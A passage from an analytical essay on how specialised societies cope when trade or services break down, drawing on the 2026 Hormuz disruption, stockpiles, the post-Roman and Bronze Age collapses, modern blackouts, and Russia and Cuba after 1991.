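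Specialisation had even helped in one respect, because buying grain abroad had left Britain with a great deal of fertile grassland in reserve. Olson contrasted Britain with Germany in the First World War, which had protected its farmers with tariffs and grew most of its own food in 1914 but went much hungrier, partly because of bad administration. The comparison is not quite fair to self-sufficiency, however, because the Allied blockade was tighter than the German one and the German army took men, horses and nitrogen from the farms.

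Britain in 1940 was also less specialised than it is now. It had around a million farm workers, many village blacksmiths, and many older people who had grown up with horses. The other half of its food imports kept arriving, along with tractors and fuel from America. Olson's case shows how much a competent state can do with half its imports, but it is weaker evidence about what such a state could do with none.

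### Rare earths and the Strait of Hormuz

More recent interruptions have tested substitution harder. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and magnets containing them. China made around nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in car motors, wind turbines and missiles. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki halted production of a small car in Japan.

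The rare-earth shortage had a noticeable effect in the United States because a motor designed around a magnet will not run without it. By Hulten's theorem the effect should have been too small to notice, since the country had been spending less than $200 million a year on imported rare-earth metals and compounds. The shortage eased over the summer, mainly because China issued more licences after negotiations. Developing new supplies takes much longer. In July 2025 the American government agreed to guarantee a mining company a minimum price, nearly twice the market price at the time, but the magnet factory the government was supporting was not due to open until 2028. Japan lost access to Chinese rare earths for some weeks in 2010 and spent the next decade reducing China's share of its supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

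The interruption of 2026 was far larger. War broke out in the Gulf in late February, and commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz shrank. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a third of its traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, normally pass through the strait. Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) reports early figures from the International Trade Centre, a UN and World Trade Organization agency, showing a 95 per cent drop in natural gas exports. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send some of their oil around the strait by pipeline, but Qatar, one of the largest exporters of LNG, has no such route for its gas. LNG, which had helped Germany to replace gas from a pipeline in 2022, was now in short supply.

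Fertiliser was still scarce in the autumn. In October, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) reported analysts' warnings of smaller harvests and rising food prices. If the region's urea exports fell by the same 70 per cent, nearly a quarter of the world's traded urea was missing. Most countries with large farm sectors make much of their own urea, and only about three tenths of all urea is traded internationally, so the direct loss would be about 7 per cent of world production. The real loss was probably greater, because India and its neighbours make urea from imported gas.

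Higher prices helped ration the remaining fertiliser. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reported that urea was at its most expensive since 2022. Farmers can respond by replacing maize with soya, which takes nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria, or by using less fertiliser where the soil is already rich. In September, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from the food policy research institute IFPRI, described "a mixed picture for global prices and supplies". A UN official was more worried, warning in Gulf News' *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity.

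Both may be right, since a world market can cope on average while its poorest customers do not. A fertiliser shortage is also hard to make up for later. A car factory can recover some lost production with overtime, but a farmer who has no nitrogen in the growing season cannot add it after the harvest. The full effect on food supplies will only become clear in 2027.

### Stocks that buy time

Governments can ensure that stockpiles cover the period when substitution is hardest. Switzerland produces only about half of its food and has no coast, so it requires companies that import certain goods to keep stocks of them. These cover roughly three to four months of normal demand for staples such as sugar, rice, cooking oil and grain. Companies also hold stocks of fuel, medicines and fertiliser. They own the goods and rotate them through their ordinary business, so little goes stale. Levies on imports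 pay for the storage, which costs each resident roughly ten to twenty francs a year.

A stock lasts longer than its label suggests, because it has to cover only the gap between supply and use:

months covered = S / (c − d)

S is the stock in months of normal use, c is the share of supply that has stopped, and d is the share of normal use that people can do without. If a country holds four months of food and loses the half of its supply that it imports, the stock lasts eight months. If people also manage with 20 per cent less, by wasting less and feeding less grain to animals, it lasts more than thirteen months, long enough to plant and harvest a different crop. A stock and a little substitution therefore help much more together than separately. The calculation assumes that farms at home keep producing as normal, so stocks of diesel and fertiliser matter as much as stocks of rice.

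The Swiss have drawn on their stocks several times, for example releasing fuel when the Rhine was too low for barges, and nitrogen fertiliser when prices soared in late 2021. In 2019 the government proposed to stop storing coffee, arguing that it has almost no calories, but backed down after an outcry.

Finland, which has a long border with Russia and depends on shipping through the Baltic, aims to store enough grain for at least six months' consumption and keeps reserves of seed. It also holds about five months' worth of imported fuels. Its National Emergency Supply Agency opened its stores of medical masks in March 2020, when most of Europe was severely short of them. The agency also brings together companies in each industry to plan for shortages, so that the people who would have to improvise already know one another.

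These stocks would help most if the interruption ended, or people could build a replacement, within a year. They would not sustain Switzerland through a decade without trade.

### What adaptation depends on

Having more time made adapting much easier in nearly every case. American subsidiaries could not replace Japanese parts within weeks, whereas Carvalho and colleagues, measuring over a year, estimated that Japanese firms could replace one material with another fairly well. Germany had a summer to prepare, and Britain had begun to plan food control before 1939.

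Adaptation also required skilled people. The engineers at Naka and the farmers who ploughed up English pasture were specialists, and they were alive, fed and able to reach their work. A society with few generalists can do well in this kind of crisis because its specialists only have to switch to a related task. None of these crises killed or scattered more than a small fraction of a country's skilled workers.

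Prices and public policy steered the effort. When gas prices rose fivefold, a household that had paid €500 a year faced a bill of €2,500. Germany paid such a household about €1,040, based on its past use, so it still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. A price cap of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would have given similar relief, but the household would have saved only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour. The scheme needed accurate meters, working banks and a government that could borrow.

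Finally, Germany could buy more gas from other suppliers. Without those extra imports, and ignoring what it could take from storage, it would have had to cut its gas use by about 41 per cent instead of 20. If gas is worth 1 per cent of output and the elasticity is 0.1, the production function implies that output falls by 0.7 per cent with the smaller cut and 8 per cent with the larger one. With an elasticity of 0.05, the losses are 2.7 per cent and 25 per cent. These figures assume that Germany lost only its Russian gas.

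## Did specialised societies of the past fall harder?

The countries in those examples adapted while their governments, banks and railways kept working. Britain had no such help when Roman rule ended, so it is a harder test. Rome had ruled most of the island since AD 43, but by about 410 the emperors had stopped sending it soldiers, officials or coins.

The Oxford historian Bryan Ward-Perkins (2005), in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, argued that specialisation made Rome's decline much worse. Roman workshops turned out good, cheap goods in bulk. They needed skilled workers, many customers with cash, and hundreds of people to maintain the roads, boats, wagons and inns that linked the two. Ordinary people came to rely on makers who were sometimes hundreds of miles away, and the simpler local crafts their ancestors had relied on died out. When long-distance trade failed, it was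 "not possible to fall back immediately on effective self-help". Ward-Perkins thinks that self-contained regions would have come through the same troubles damaged but recognisable.

His theory predicts that people in Britain ended up worse off than before the Roman conquest, because they had lost the older skills as well as what the Romans brought.

### What disappeared

Roman goods reached the poor as well as the rich. *The Disappearance of Comfort* (Oxford University Press, 2005), a book extract, describes a north Italian peasant who might eat off tableware made near Naples, store liquids in a jar from North Africa and sleep under a tiled roof. Porreca's *Resource Depletion, Despotism and the End of Empires* notes that small copper coins circulated even in remote provinces, which suggests that people of all classes bought things with cash.

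The table compares southern Britain at four dates, mostly following Ward-Perkins.

| | Before AD 43 | About 350 | About 500 | About 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery | Yes | Yes, in bulk | No | Yes, at Ipswich |
| Locally struck or regularly supplied coins | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coastal trading towns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New buildings in mortared stone or brick | No | Yes | No | A few churches |

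The potter's wheel disappeared from Britain for almost 300 years, and people shaped crumbly pots by hand. When East Anglians buried a ruler at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century, they put a wheel-made pottery bottle in the grave among the gold and silver. It was probably a prized import, but a Roman peasant would have thought it ordinary. Britain in 500 therefore seems to have been worse off in trade and manufacturing than it was before the Romans came.

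Robin Fleming, a historian at Boston College, took the argument further in *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021). Boston College's *School Notes* (2021) lists skills that largely disappeared, including smelting iron and copper, making planks, quarrying stone, tanning, commercial butchery and horticulture. Roman smelting sites have enormous heaps of slag (furnace waste), whereas the few sites from the fifth and sixth centuries typically have a few kilograms. Smiths reworked Roman scrap instead of smelting new metal. Carpenters used wooden pegs in place of nails, and hobnailed boots and nailed coffins went out of use.

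People also reused what the Romans had left behind. At Bath, scavengers hacked out the lead clamps that held the temple stones together. *Robin Fleming* (Esmonde Cleary, 2022), a review of Fleming's book, describes fifth-century households using pots from the first or second century, probably dug out of old cemeteries. Nearly all the stone in English churches came from Roman ruins until the eleventh century, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Medieval recycling* (2010).

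This was a grace period, and its length depended on the material. Pots broke within a few generations, while the stone lasted for six centuries. The leftovers may also have helped the skills die out, because nobody needs to quarry stone or smelt ore while there is rubble and scrap to collect. Despite the leftovers, most people were "profoundly poor" for three or four generations, according to *Recycling in Britain after the Fall of Rome's Metal Economy* (Fleming, 2012).

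### Lost skills or lost customers?

A craft can disappear because nobody knows how to do it or because nobody can pay for it. Ward-Perkins suggests, though he admits it is hard to believe, that Britain no longer had enough customers to support any specialised potters. Like Adam Smith's would-be butchers and bakers in the Highlands, potters would have had to farm instead. If they trained no apprentices, their tacit knowledge died with them. On this account, the loss of skill was mostly a result of the economic collapse. That loss helps to explain why the crafts took so long to return, but not why the economy fell so far.

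Immigration might explain part of the change. Settlers from northern Germany and Denmark built in timber and made pots by hand before they came, so they had no Roman skills to lose. But few of them had reached the lands around the Severn by 550, and people there seem to have stopped making pots altogether, though they had once used plenty of Roman pottery.

Farming held up much better than the crafts. Pollen from lowland Britain suggests that most farmland stayed open instead of turning back into forest, though some farmers switched from grain to grazing. Many fruits, vegetables and herbs that the Romans introduced could not survive without expert care, and Esmonde Cleary notes that some disappeared for a thousand years or more. The staple crops and animals remained, along with the people who knew how to raise them.

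### Across the Channel

Other regions lost less than Britain, except for parts of coastal Spain, which did as badly. Ward-Perkins reports that northern Italy kept some wheel-made pottery, although by the seventh century a simple cooking pot had replaced most of the jugs, bowls and casseroles of a Roman kitchen. Potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland went on supplying wide areas. North Africa exported dwindling amounts of tableware until the late seventh century.

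Italy and North Africa were more specialised than Britain and yet kept more, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. Ward-Perkins replies that the Mediterranean started from a higher level, so its decline may have been just as large. He adds that parts of Italy also ended up below their pre-Roman level. But his evidence includes Greek temples and Etruscan tombs, which are a poor guide to how ordinary people lived.

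I think the fate of the government explains the difference better. Frankish kings in Gaul and Gothic kings in Italy took over working towns, estates and mints. In Britain, much of the demand for goods had come from the army and from landowners with ties to the state, and both disappeared. By the late fourth century, British pottery production had also moved into fewer, larger centres that supplied whole regions, so no one was left to take over when they closed. Esmonde Cleary criticises Fleming for taking the collapse for granted and not asking why Britain was so different.

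The historian Bret Devereaux argues in his blog series, ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), that the loss of trade also reduced the food supply. Farmers in southern Spain could concentrate on olives because ships reliably brought other goods. Once trade became unreliable, they had to grow a bit of everything, so the same land produced less and populations shrank. In western Europe the number of rural sites often fell by half or more, and in one survey near Rome by three quarters. The average cow stood 115.5 centimetres high before the Romans, 120 under them and 112 afterwards. If weight varies with the cube of height, early medieval cattle were about 19 per cent lighter than Roman ones. Devereaux thinks their owners were probably going hungry too.

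Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Archaeologists usually find ancient villages by their tiles and broken pots, so a village that stopped using them can appear deserted, as Devereaux acknowledges. Many regions had also been losing people since an epidemic in the 160s, probably smallpox. Even so, this is the best historical evidence that losing trade can harm people who already farm.

### The Late Bronze Age

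An earlier network of trading states around the eastern Mediterranean broke up in the century after 1200 BC. These states depended on distant suppliers for bronze, their most important metal. Bronze is roughly nine parts copper to one part tin, and the two ores rarely occur together. Much of the copper came from Cyprus, while researchers have proposed sources for the tin as far apart as Central Asia and Cornwall. A ship that sank off Uluburun, in southern Turkey, in about 1300 BC was carrying ten tonnes of copper and one tonne of tin, almost exactly the right proportions for bronze.

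In Mycenaean Greece, palaces organised much of the specialised work. Scribes at Pylos kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. They recorded perhaps 400 bronze-smiths, about a third of whom had no bronze to work with, and several hundred women who made textiles in return for rations. The fire that destroyed the palace around 1180 BC baked the tablets, which preserved them.

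After the palaces fell, Greeks went without writing for about 400 years, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Scribes seem to have used Linear B almost entirely for palace business, such as keeping accounts, which ended with the palaces. At Pylos, only a few dozen people wrote it. Greek potters sold to ordinary households and kept using the wheel. British potters had also sold to ordinary households but still lost their craft, so broad demand was not enough to save one. Working in many small places instead of a few big centres may have helped the Greek potters.

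By 1000 BC Greek smiths were making tools and weapons from iron, which needs no tin and whose ore is far more common. Some archaeologists used to think a tin shortage forced the change, though others now doubt it. Greece was still much poorer than it had been, and its population may have fallen by about half.

In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), the archaeologist Eric Cline compares how societies fared after the Late Bronze Age collapse. Cyprus and the Phoenician cities, in what is now Lebanon, did best. Cypriot smiths were among the first to work iron on a large scale. Assyria and Babylonia adapted, and kept their kings and writing. Egypt survived but never regained its former power. The Hittite Empire vanished, although small kingdoms in northern Syria carried on some of its traditions.

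The Phoenicians and Cypriots were among the societies most dependent on trade, but they found new partners and spread across the Mediterranean, so such dependence was not necessarily fatal. Luck also played a part. Tyre and Sidon seem to have escaped destruction, whereas attackers burned Ugarit, an equally commercial port further north, and nobody rebuilt it. Cline's comparison suggests what helped, but it covers too few societies, each with its own droughts, enemies and rulers, to isolate the effect of specialisation.

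### Taller skeletons

Kemp maintains that people grew taller and healthier after Rome fell. If so, measuring the fall only in pots and tiles would be misleading.

The largest study supports him. For *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk collected measurements of more than 10,000 skeletons from 500 BC to AD 750. They combined the lengths of four arm and leg bones into a single score for each fifty-year period. The score was lowest in the late first century AD, near the height of Roman power. It recovered slowly from the second century and much faster from the fifth. Jongman had earlier found the opposite in a smaller set of bones, but he now considers that result refuted.

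Romans at the empire's peak were short, even though they ate more meat, fruit and vegetables than people before or after them and lived in better houses. Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most plausible reason. Crowded towns bred infections, and busy roads and ports spread them. A child with malaria or intestinal worms grows less on the same food. When the towns emptied, people had fewer possessions but also fewer infections, so they could grow taller despite being poorer. Lower taxes and fewer mouths to feed may also have helped.

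English skeletons fit this explanation fairly well. Pitt (2025), in *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England*, examined 372 children under three and a half and 274 women of childbearing age from southern and central England. Signs of illness or poor nutrition appeared in 26 per cent of Iron Age children, 41 per cent of children from the Roman countryside and 62 per cent of those from Roman towns. Among women, the figures were 62 per cent in the Iron Age, 64 per cent in the Roman countryside and 81 per cent in Roman towns.

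In *The impact of the Roman-early medieval transition on childhood health*, Wood (2025) compared 656 people who lived in northern England before or after Roman rule ended. Average height rose from 168.0 to 173.6 centimetres among men and from 156.6 to 163.5 among women. Among people whose teeth survived, the share with enamel defects, which form when a young child is ill or underfed, fell from 61 to 23 per cent.

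Part of this improvement comes from comparing townspeople with villagers. About 84 per cent of Wood's Roman skeletons came from urban cemeteries, although most people lived in the countryside. Enamel defects affected 66 per cent of the townspeople and 38 per cent of the rural group. If a tenth of the population lived in towns, the figure for the whole Roman population would be about 41 per cent. That would halve the improvement, though this estimate relies on the teeth of just 37 rural people.

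Migration could account for some of the extra height. In 2022, Joscha Gretzinger and colleagues estimated from ancient DNA that early medieval people in eastern and southern England owed about three quarters of their ancestry to newcomers from around the North Sea. Wood cites figures for the Roman period in which Scandinavian men were 7.8 centimetres taller than British men, and Scandinavian women 4.4 centimetres taller than British women. If that gap were entirely genetic, replacing three quarters of the ancestry would add about 6 centimetres to men's height, which is as much as Wood found, but only about 3 of the 7 centimetres that women gained. Healthier childhoods in Scandinavia probably explain some of the gap, so migration likely contributed less than this. Wood thinks that living conditions mattered more than migration, partly because women gained more than men.

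Burial customs are another problem. Many early Romans, perhaps especially richer ones, cremated their dead, which would leave too many poor people among the skeletons. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole trend, while Devereaux thinks it could undermine the entire dataset. In *Heights across the last 2000 years in England*, Galofré-Vilà, Hinde and Guntupalli found the opposite trend, with heights rising under Rome and falling afterwards, though Jongman and colleagues point out that the study had only three data points for the Roman period. In Jongman's British series, the improvement began around 350, before Roman rule ended, so the collapse can't have been the improvement's only cause.

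The survivors' descendants were probably somewhat healthier, but we can't tell from the bones how many people died in the meantime. A three-year famine would not show up in a fifty-year average, and a child who dies within a week of falling ill usually leaves healthy-looking bones. Tens of thousands of people could have starved in Britain in the 420s, and the survivors' great-grandchildren could still have grown up taller than people in Roman Britain.

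### The case for continuity

Kemp's other main example is Egypt's First Intermediate Period, which followed the break-up of the Old Kingdom in about 2181 BC. He cites richer graves as evidence, along with a poem, *The Admonitions of Ipuwer*, whose narrator is horrified that a man who once could not make his own coffin now has a tomb, and that grain has become common property. Kemp reads it as the complaint of a class that had lost its privileges.

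The poem is doubtful evidence because the only known copy dates from many centuries later, and many Egyptologists treat it as literature about disorder in general. The graves are more persuasive, although ordinary people may have been buying things that custom had previously reserved for the elite. The graves also suggest that provincial workshops kept going without the royal court. Even without a central government, craftsmen had customers nearby and farmers could still use the Nile.

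*Questioning Collapse* (2010), a book edited by the anthropologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, responds to Jared Diamond's bestseller *Collapse* (2005). It objects to the word "collapse" and argues that people usually move, adapt and carry on. Millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and Maya scribes were still writing books when the Spanish arrived, some six centuries after the great southern cities emptied. Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blame Easter Island's worst loss of population on foreign diseases and slave raids rather than on the islanders.

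Diamond replied in *Nature* that it makes no sense to call a society resilient when most of its people disappear or it loses writing and government for centuries. He has a point, since a language can survive among a tenth of its former speakers. But the Maya example still matters for generalist skills, because most of the families who left the cities had always been farmers and could clear a plot and plant maize elsewhere.

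### Counting states

Large datasets make it harder to pick only the cases that suit a theory. Kemp's Mortality of States dataset covers more than 300 states over 5,000 years. *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues, used data of this kind to test whether old states are more likely to end than young ones.

If the risk h of ending were the same every year, the average lifespan would be 1/h and a state's chance of surviving another t years would be:

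chance of survival = e^(−h × t)

With Kemp's average lifespan of 326 years, h would be about 0.3 per cent, and a state of any age would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting another century. Samuel Arbesman's 2011 study of 41 empires found roughly this pattern. Scheffer and colleagues, who had many more cases, found that the risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off.

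They mention growing complexity as a possible reason, along with environmental damage, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense. The finding is consistent with Tainter's theory of rising costs, but the ages of states can't show which explanation is right. A state can also end without its society collapsing. One Chinese dynasty could replace another while potters and weavers kept working as before. Kemp's finding that empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average has the same limitation, because a large empire is not necessarily a specialised one.

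None of these results uses a direct measure of specialisation. Seshat, the largest historical dataset, records whether a society had professional soldiers, full-time officials, judges, markets and coins. These are signs of specialisation, but they don't show how much of their food or pottery ordinary households bought. In 1973 the anthropologists George Murdock and Caterina Provost scored 186 societies on how many specialised crafts they had. But they scored each society at only one date, usually in the nineteenth or twentieth century, so their scores can't show whether the more specialised societies fell harder.

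A proper test would measure how much each region bought from elsewhere before a collapse and how far its living standards fell afterwards. Archaeologists could attempt this for the Roman Empire, because they can often trace a pot to where it was made. The evidence so far comes from a handful of regions, and the comparison between Britain and Italy suggests that specialisation was at most one of several causes.

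### Nine farmers in ten

These cases are hard to apply to the present mainly because about nine in ten people in these societies farmed. When British potters stopped work, their customers lost good pots but kept their fields, animals and farming skills. Specialised manufacturing could therefore collapse almost completely without removing most people's source of food.

Ward-Perkins writes that the Romans had gone only some way along the road to "specialization and helplessness", whereas modern people could not meet their needs locally even in an emergency. He therefore expects a modern collapse to be worse. This is a reasonable inference, but it extends a pattern seen in pots, tiles and coins to food, which the Roman evidence barely tests. Most people in Britain in 420 and in Greece in 1150 BC already knew how to farm.

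## How did people cope when modern economies and services broke down?

Few people in a modern city could feed themselves by farming, as post-Roman farmers did, so the last sixty years are a closer test of Kemp's argument. No industrial society has collapsed completely in that time. But large regions have lost electricity, Somalia lost its government, and Russia, Cuba and North Korea lost the trading system they all relied on.

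### New York, 1977

Kemp uses the New York blackout of 13 July 1977 to show where modern dependence can lead. Lightning struck power lines north of the city on a hot evening, and within an hour the whole grid had shut down. Eight or nine million people had no electricity for up to 25 hours. In the Aeon essay, Kemp writes that police arrested 4,500 looters and that 550 officers were injured.

Official figures are somewhat lower. In *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, Corwin and Miles (1978) counted 2,931 arrests, 436 injured officers, 1,037 fires, 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism, and two deaths. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (1978) gives 3,776 arrests. The disorder was serious on any of these counts. Corwin and Miles attribute almost half of the blackout's cost of at least $350 million to looting and arson.

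However, New York had also lost power in November 1965, when a blackout cut off 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The city was dark for about twelve hours. Recorded crime fell during that blackout, according to the Congressional Research Service. The broadcaster PBS describes New Yorkers directing traffic, sharing candles and helping firefighters rescue some of the 800,000 commuters stuck in the subway.

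The city relied on electricity about as much in 1965 as in 1977, so dependence alone cannot explain the looting. Kemp also blames the economic downturn of the 1970s. New York had nearly gone bankrupt in 1975, and Baruch College's *Blackouts night of terror* describes how cuts to city services and rising unemployment put poor families under growing strain. The 1977 blackout also came during a heat wave, whereas the 1965 one fell on a cool, moonlit night.

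The looting also varied greatly between places that lost power on the same night. Brooklyn had 55 per cent of the damage among businesses that applied to the city's emergency aid fund, while Queens and Staten Island had very little. In suburban Westchester County, looters hit 43 shops. When New York lost power again in August 2003, for more than a day in some districts, the police made fewer arrests than on an ordinary summer day.

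What happened to emergency services in 1977 better supports Kemp's point about dependence. Corwin and Miles report that many hospitals had trouble starting or running their generators, and that some had no refrigeration for their blood banks. Rescue crews struggled to refuel because petrol pumps ran on electricity. In Westchester, fire station doors had electric motors and would not open.

Organisations that had learned from the 1965 blackout did better. The airports had bought standby generators, which kept radar and navigation equipment working. Subway dispatchers noticed power surges and told drivers to stop at the next station, so only a few trains got stuck. The Congressional Research Service thought New York probably made up about 90 per cent of its lost output within a few days.

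### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how the grid serving 55 million people failed in less than a minute and a half. Wind and solar plants in Spain began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, causing more plants to disconnect. The automatic system that cuts off customers when supply runs short then made things worse, because disconnecting customers also raises the voltage.

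Connections between grids spread the blackout to Portugal but also helped Spain recover. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own and lost power only because its grid was tied to Spain's. The lines to France disconnected automatically, which stopped the failure from reaching the rest of Europe. Engineers later used electricity from France and Morocco to help restart the Spanish grid. Parts of northern and southern Spain had power again by about 17:00, and 99 per cent of Spanish demand was being met by early the next morning.

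The authorities reported eight deaths from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Four were caused by what people used in place of mains electricity, such as indoor generators or candles. To find deaths that officials might have missed, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used records from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout. Spain had about 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95 per cent chance that the true number lay between 28 and 300. Most of these extra deaths were among women aged 85 or over. Portugal had no clear increase.

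Over the full week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear either. This may be because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they would have otherwise, or because ordinary variation over seven days hid a real increase. Interrupted home nursing and medical equipment without power are plausible causes of the extra deaths, but Konstantinoudis and Riou had no data on causes of death.

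The streets stayed calm during the blackout. In a survey by CIS, Spain's public polling institute, 88 per cent of people rated the behaviour of those around them as good or very good, 4 per cent rated it as bad, and 78 per cent said they had not been afraid (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). The local newspaper Periódico Avenida reports that about 150,000 passengers left the Madrid Metro through tunnels and stations without anyone needing medical help. In Galicia, the National Police recorded five offences on the day of the blackout and thirteen the day before, according to the news site Vigoé, though the region had put an unprecedented number of police on duty.

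Woodward (2026) writes in *Spain's 2025 blackout one year on* of "panic" in dimly lit supermarkets as shoppers filled their trolleys. Buying food seems quite sensible when nobody knows how long a blackout will last, even if it leaves less for the next customer. Many households lacked simple equipment. In the CIS survey, half of the people owned a battery radio, a third had an emergency kit, and about one in seven had missed having a way to cook without electricity.

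### Texas, 2021

The Texas power failure of February 2021 was far deadlier. Ice and severe cold stopped power stations, gas wells and pipelines while demand for heating soared. The grid's operators cut off millions of customers to prevent a complete failure, which they later said had been less than five minutes away. Some of these cuts stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further. Texas keeps its grid largely separate from those of other states, so it could import very little power.

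In a survey by the University of Houston, about two thirds of Texans said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and nearly half had lost running water. Pipes froze and burst, and water plants had no electricity. The state counted 246 deaths, about two thirds of them from hypothermia. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning after they ran car engines in garages or burned charcoal indoors. An analysis of death records by BuzzFeed News estimated the toll at around 700.

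| | New York, 1977 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Texas, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without power | 8 to 9 million | 55 million | More than 10 million |
| Length | Up to 25 hours | About 10 hours for most people | 42 hours on average, up to four days |
| Reported deaths | 2 | 8 | 246 |
| Estimated extra deaths | No reliable estimate | About 167 in Spain | About 700 |
| Looting | Widespread | Very little | Very little |
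| First to fail | Power lines, from lightning | Control of voltage | Power stations and gas supply, from cold |

Disorder is a poor guide to how dangerous a breakdown is. Looting was worst in the blackout with the fewest reported deaths, and there was little disorder in the one with the most. In Texas, people died because they could not heat their homes for a few winter days. The carbon monoxide deaths also show that a fallback can be dangerous for people who are not used to it. People who regularly heat a room with charcoal learn to let in air, but those using it in an emergency may not know to.

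### Panic and cooperation

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp calls mass panic a myth. He cites about fifty years of research on earthquakes, hurricanes, bombings and terrorist attacks, in which people usually organised themselves quickly to rescue and look after one another. These findings fit awkwardly with his earlier use of New York as a warning, although looting in the dark is not panic.

Much of the research comes from the Disaster Research Center, which the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli helped to found at Ohio State University in 1963. Quarantelli found that panic, which he defined as headlong flight by people who ignore everyone else, was rare and most likely when people believed their last way out was about to close. Looting after disasters was also less common than news reports suggested. The best-known exception was on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where people looted on a large scale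 after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Quarantelli put this down to great inequality, high existing crime and a weak police force, on an island that was cut off from help.

The main reason to doubt that the usual findings would hold in a societal collapse is the lack of outside help. After most disasters, so many volunteers and supplies arrive from outside that they block the roads. A family will share its last bottles of water more readily if it expects a delivery in the morning. Quarantelli himself distinguished disasters from catastrophes, in which most of a community's buildings and services are damaged, local officials cannot do their jobs, and neighbouring towns cannot help because they have been hit too. Such a catastrophe is close to the correlated shock in Kemp's argument.

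Behaviour also changes as shortages continue. In 1980 the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared accounts of many famines and found a common sequence. At first people became more generous and more active. As hunger went on, they shared only with close relatives, and in the worst stage even households broke up. The blackouts ended well within the first stage, so we can learn very little from them about how people in Madrid or Houston would behave after three months without deliveries.

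### Russia after 1991

Longer breakdowns are rare in industrial countries, but the end of the Soviet Union led to three, in Russia, Cuba and North Korea. The Soviet government had sold oil, grain and machinery to its allies on easy terms, and this trade broke down between 1989 and 1992. The shock was milder for Russia, which had been the main supplier and still had its own oil, gas and wheat fields, than for Cuba and North Korea, which had depended on imports.

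Even so, Russian output fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998, more than American output fell in the Great Depression. Millions of people went months without wages. Male life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. A 2003 study in the *British Medical Journal* estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more adults died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 rates.

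The extra deaths were mostly from heart disease, alcohol, accidents, suicide and violence, and hardly any were from starvation. Working-age men suffered most. Economic stress is a likely cause, but alcohol policy also played a part. Mikhail Gorbachev had restricted alcohol sales in the late 1980s, which kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few more years and delayed some deaths until the early 1990s.

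Household plots are a popular explanation for why Russians did not go hungry. Many city families had a dacha (a small country house with a garden) or an allotment, and knew how to grow food on it. According to official statistics, households grew about two thirds of Russia's potatoes in 1990 and more than nine tenths by the end of the decade. Their share of vegetables rose from under a third to about three quarters. These shares rose partly because the big farms declined, but households also grew about 40 per cent more potatoes than before and three times as many vegetables.

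The plots supplied only part of the country's food. In 1999 households grew roughly 200 kilograms of potatoes for each Russian. Eating all of them would have given each person about 400 kilocalories a day, less than a fifth of what an adult needs, and many were fed to pigs or planted as seed. Most of the rest of the diet still came from bread, and big farms grew nearly all the grain.

The sociologist Simon Clarke called the Russian "urban peasant" a myth. In surveys of four cities in 1998, Clarke and colleagues found that the poorest households were less likely to grow food, perhaps because working a plot required tools, bus fares and people healthy enough to do it. Households that grew food spent about as much money on food as those that did not. The plots probably improved people's diets and gave them some security, but many of the people in greatest need did not have one.

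Livestock were a larger buffer. Russia's grain harvest in 1998 was less than half that of 1990, but the Soviet Union had fed most of its grain to animals. As farmers roughly halved their cattle herds, people ate less meat and a larger share of the grain went into bread. Britain had done something similar when it ploughed up pasture in the Second World War.

### Cuba's Special Period

Cuba had much less to fall back on. *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances* reports that the country lost about 80 per cent of its foreign trade and had been importing about half its food. Oil imports fell by around half and fertiliser imports by about three quarters. The economy shrank by roughly a third between 1989 and 1993, during what the government called the "Special Period in Time of Peace".

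Farmers replaced tractors with oxen, whose numbers rose from roughly 160,000 in 1990 to nearly 400,000 by the end of the decade. Havana bought more than a million bicycles from China. City people planted vegetables on waste ground, often in raised beds of compost because the soil was poor. The government gave them land and advice, and in 1993 it broke up most of the big state farms into cooperatives.

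Food was still very short. The average daily supply fell from 2,899 kilocalories per person in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. A lack of vitamins contributed to an outbreak of nerve disease that damaged the eyesight or limbs of about 50,000 people. Anaemia became more common among infants and pregnant women, and more people caught tuberculosis.

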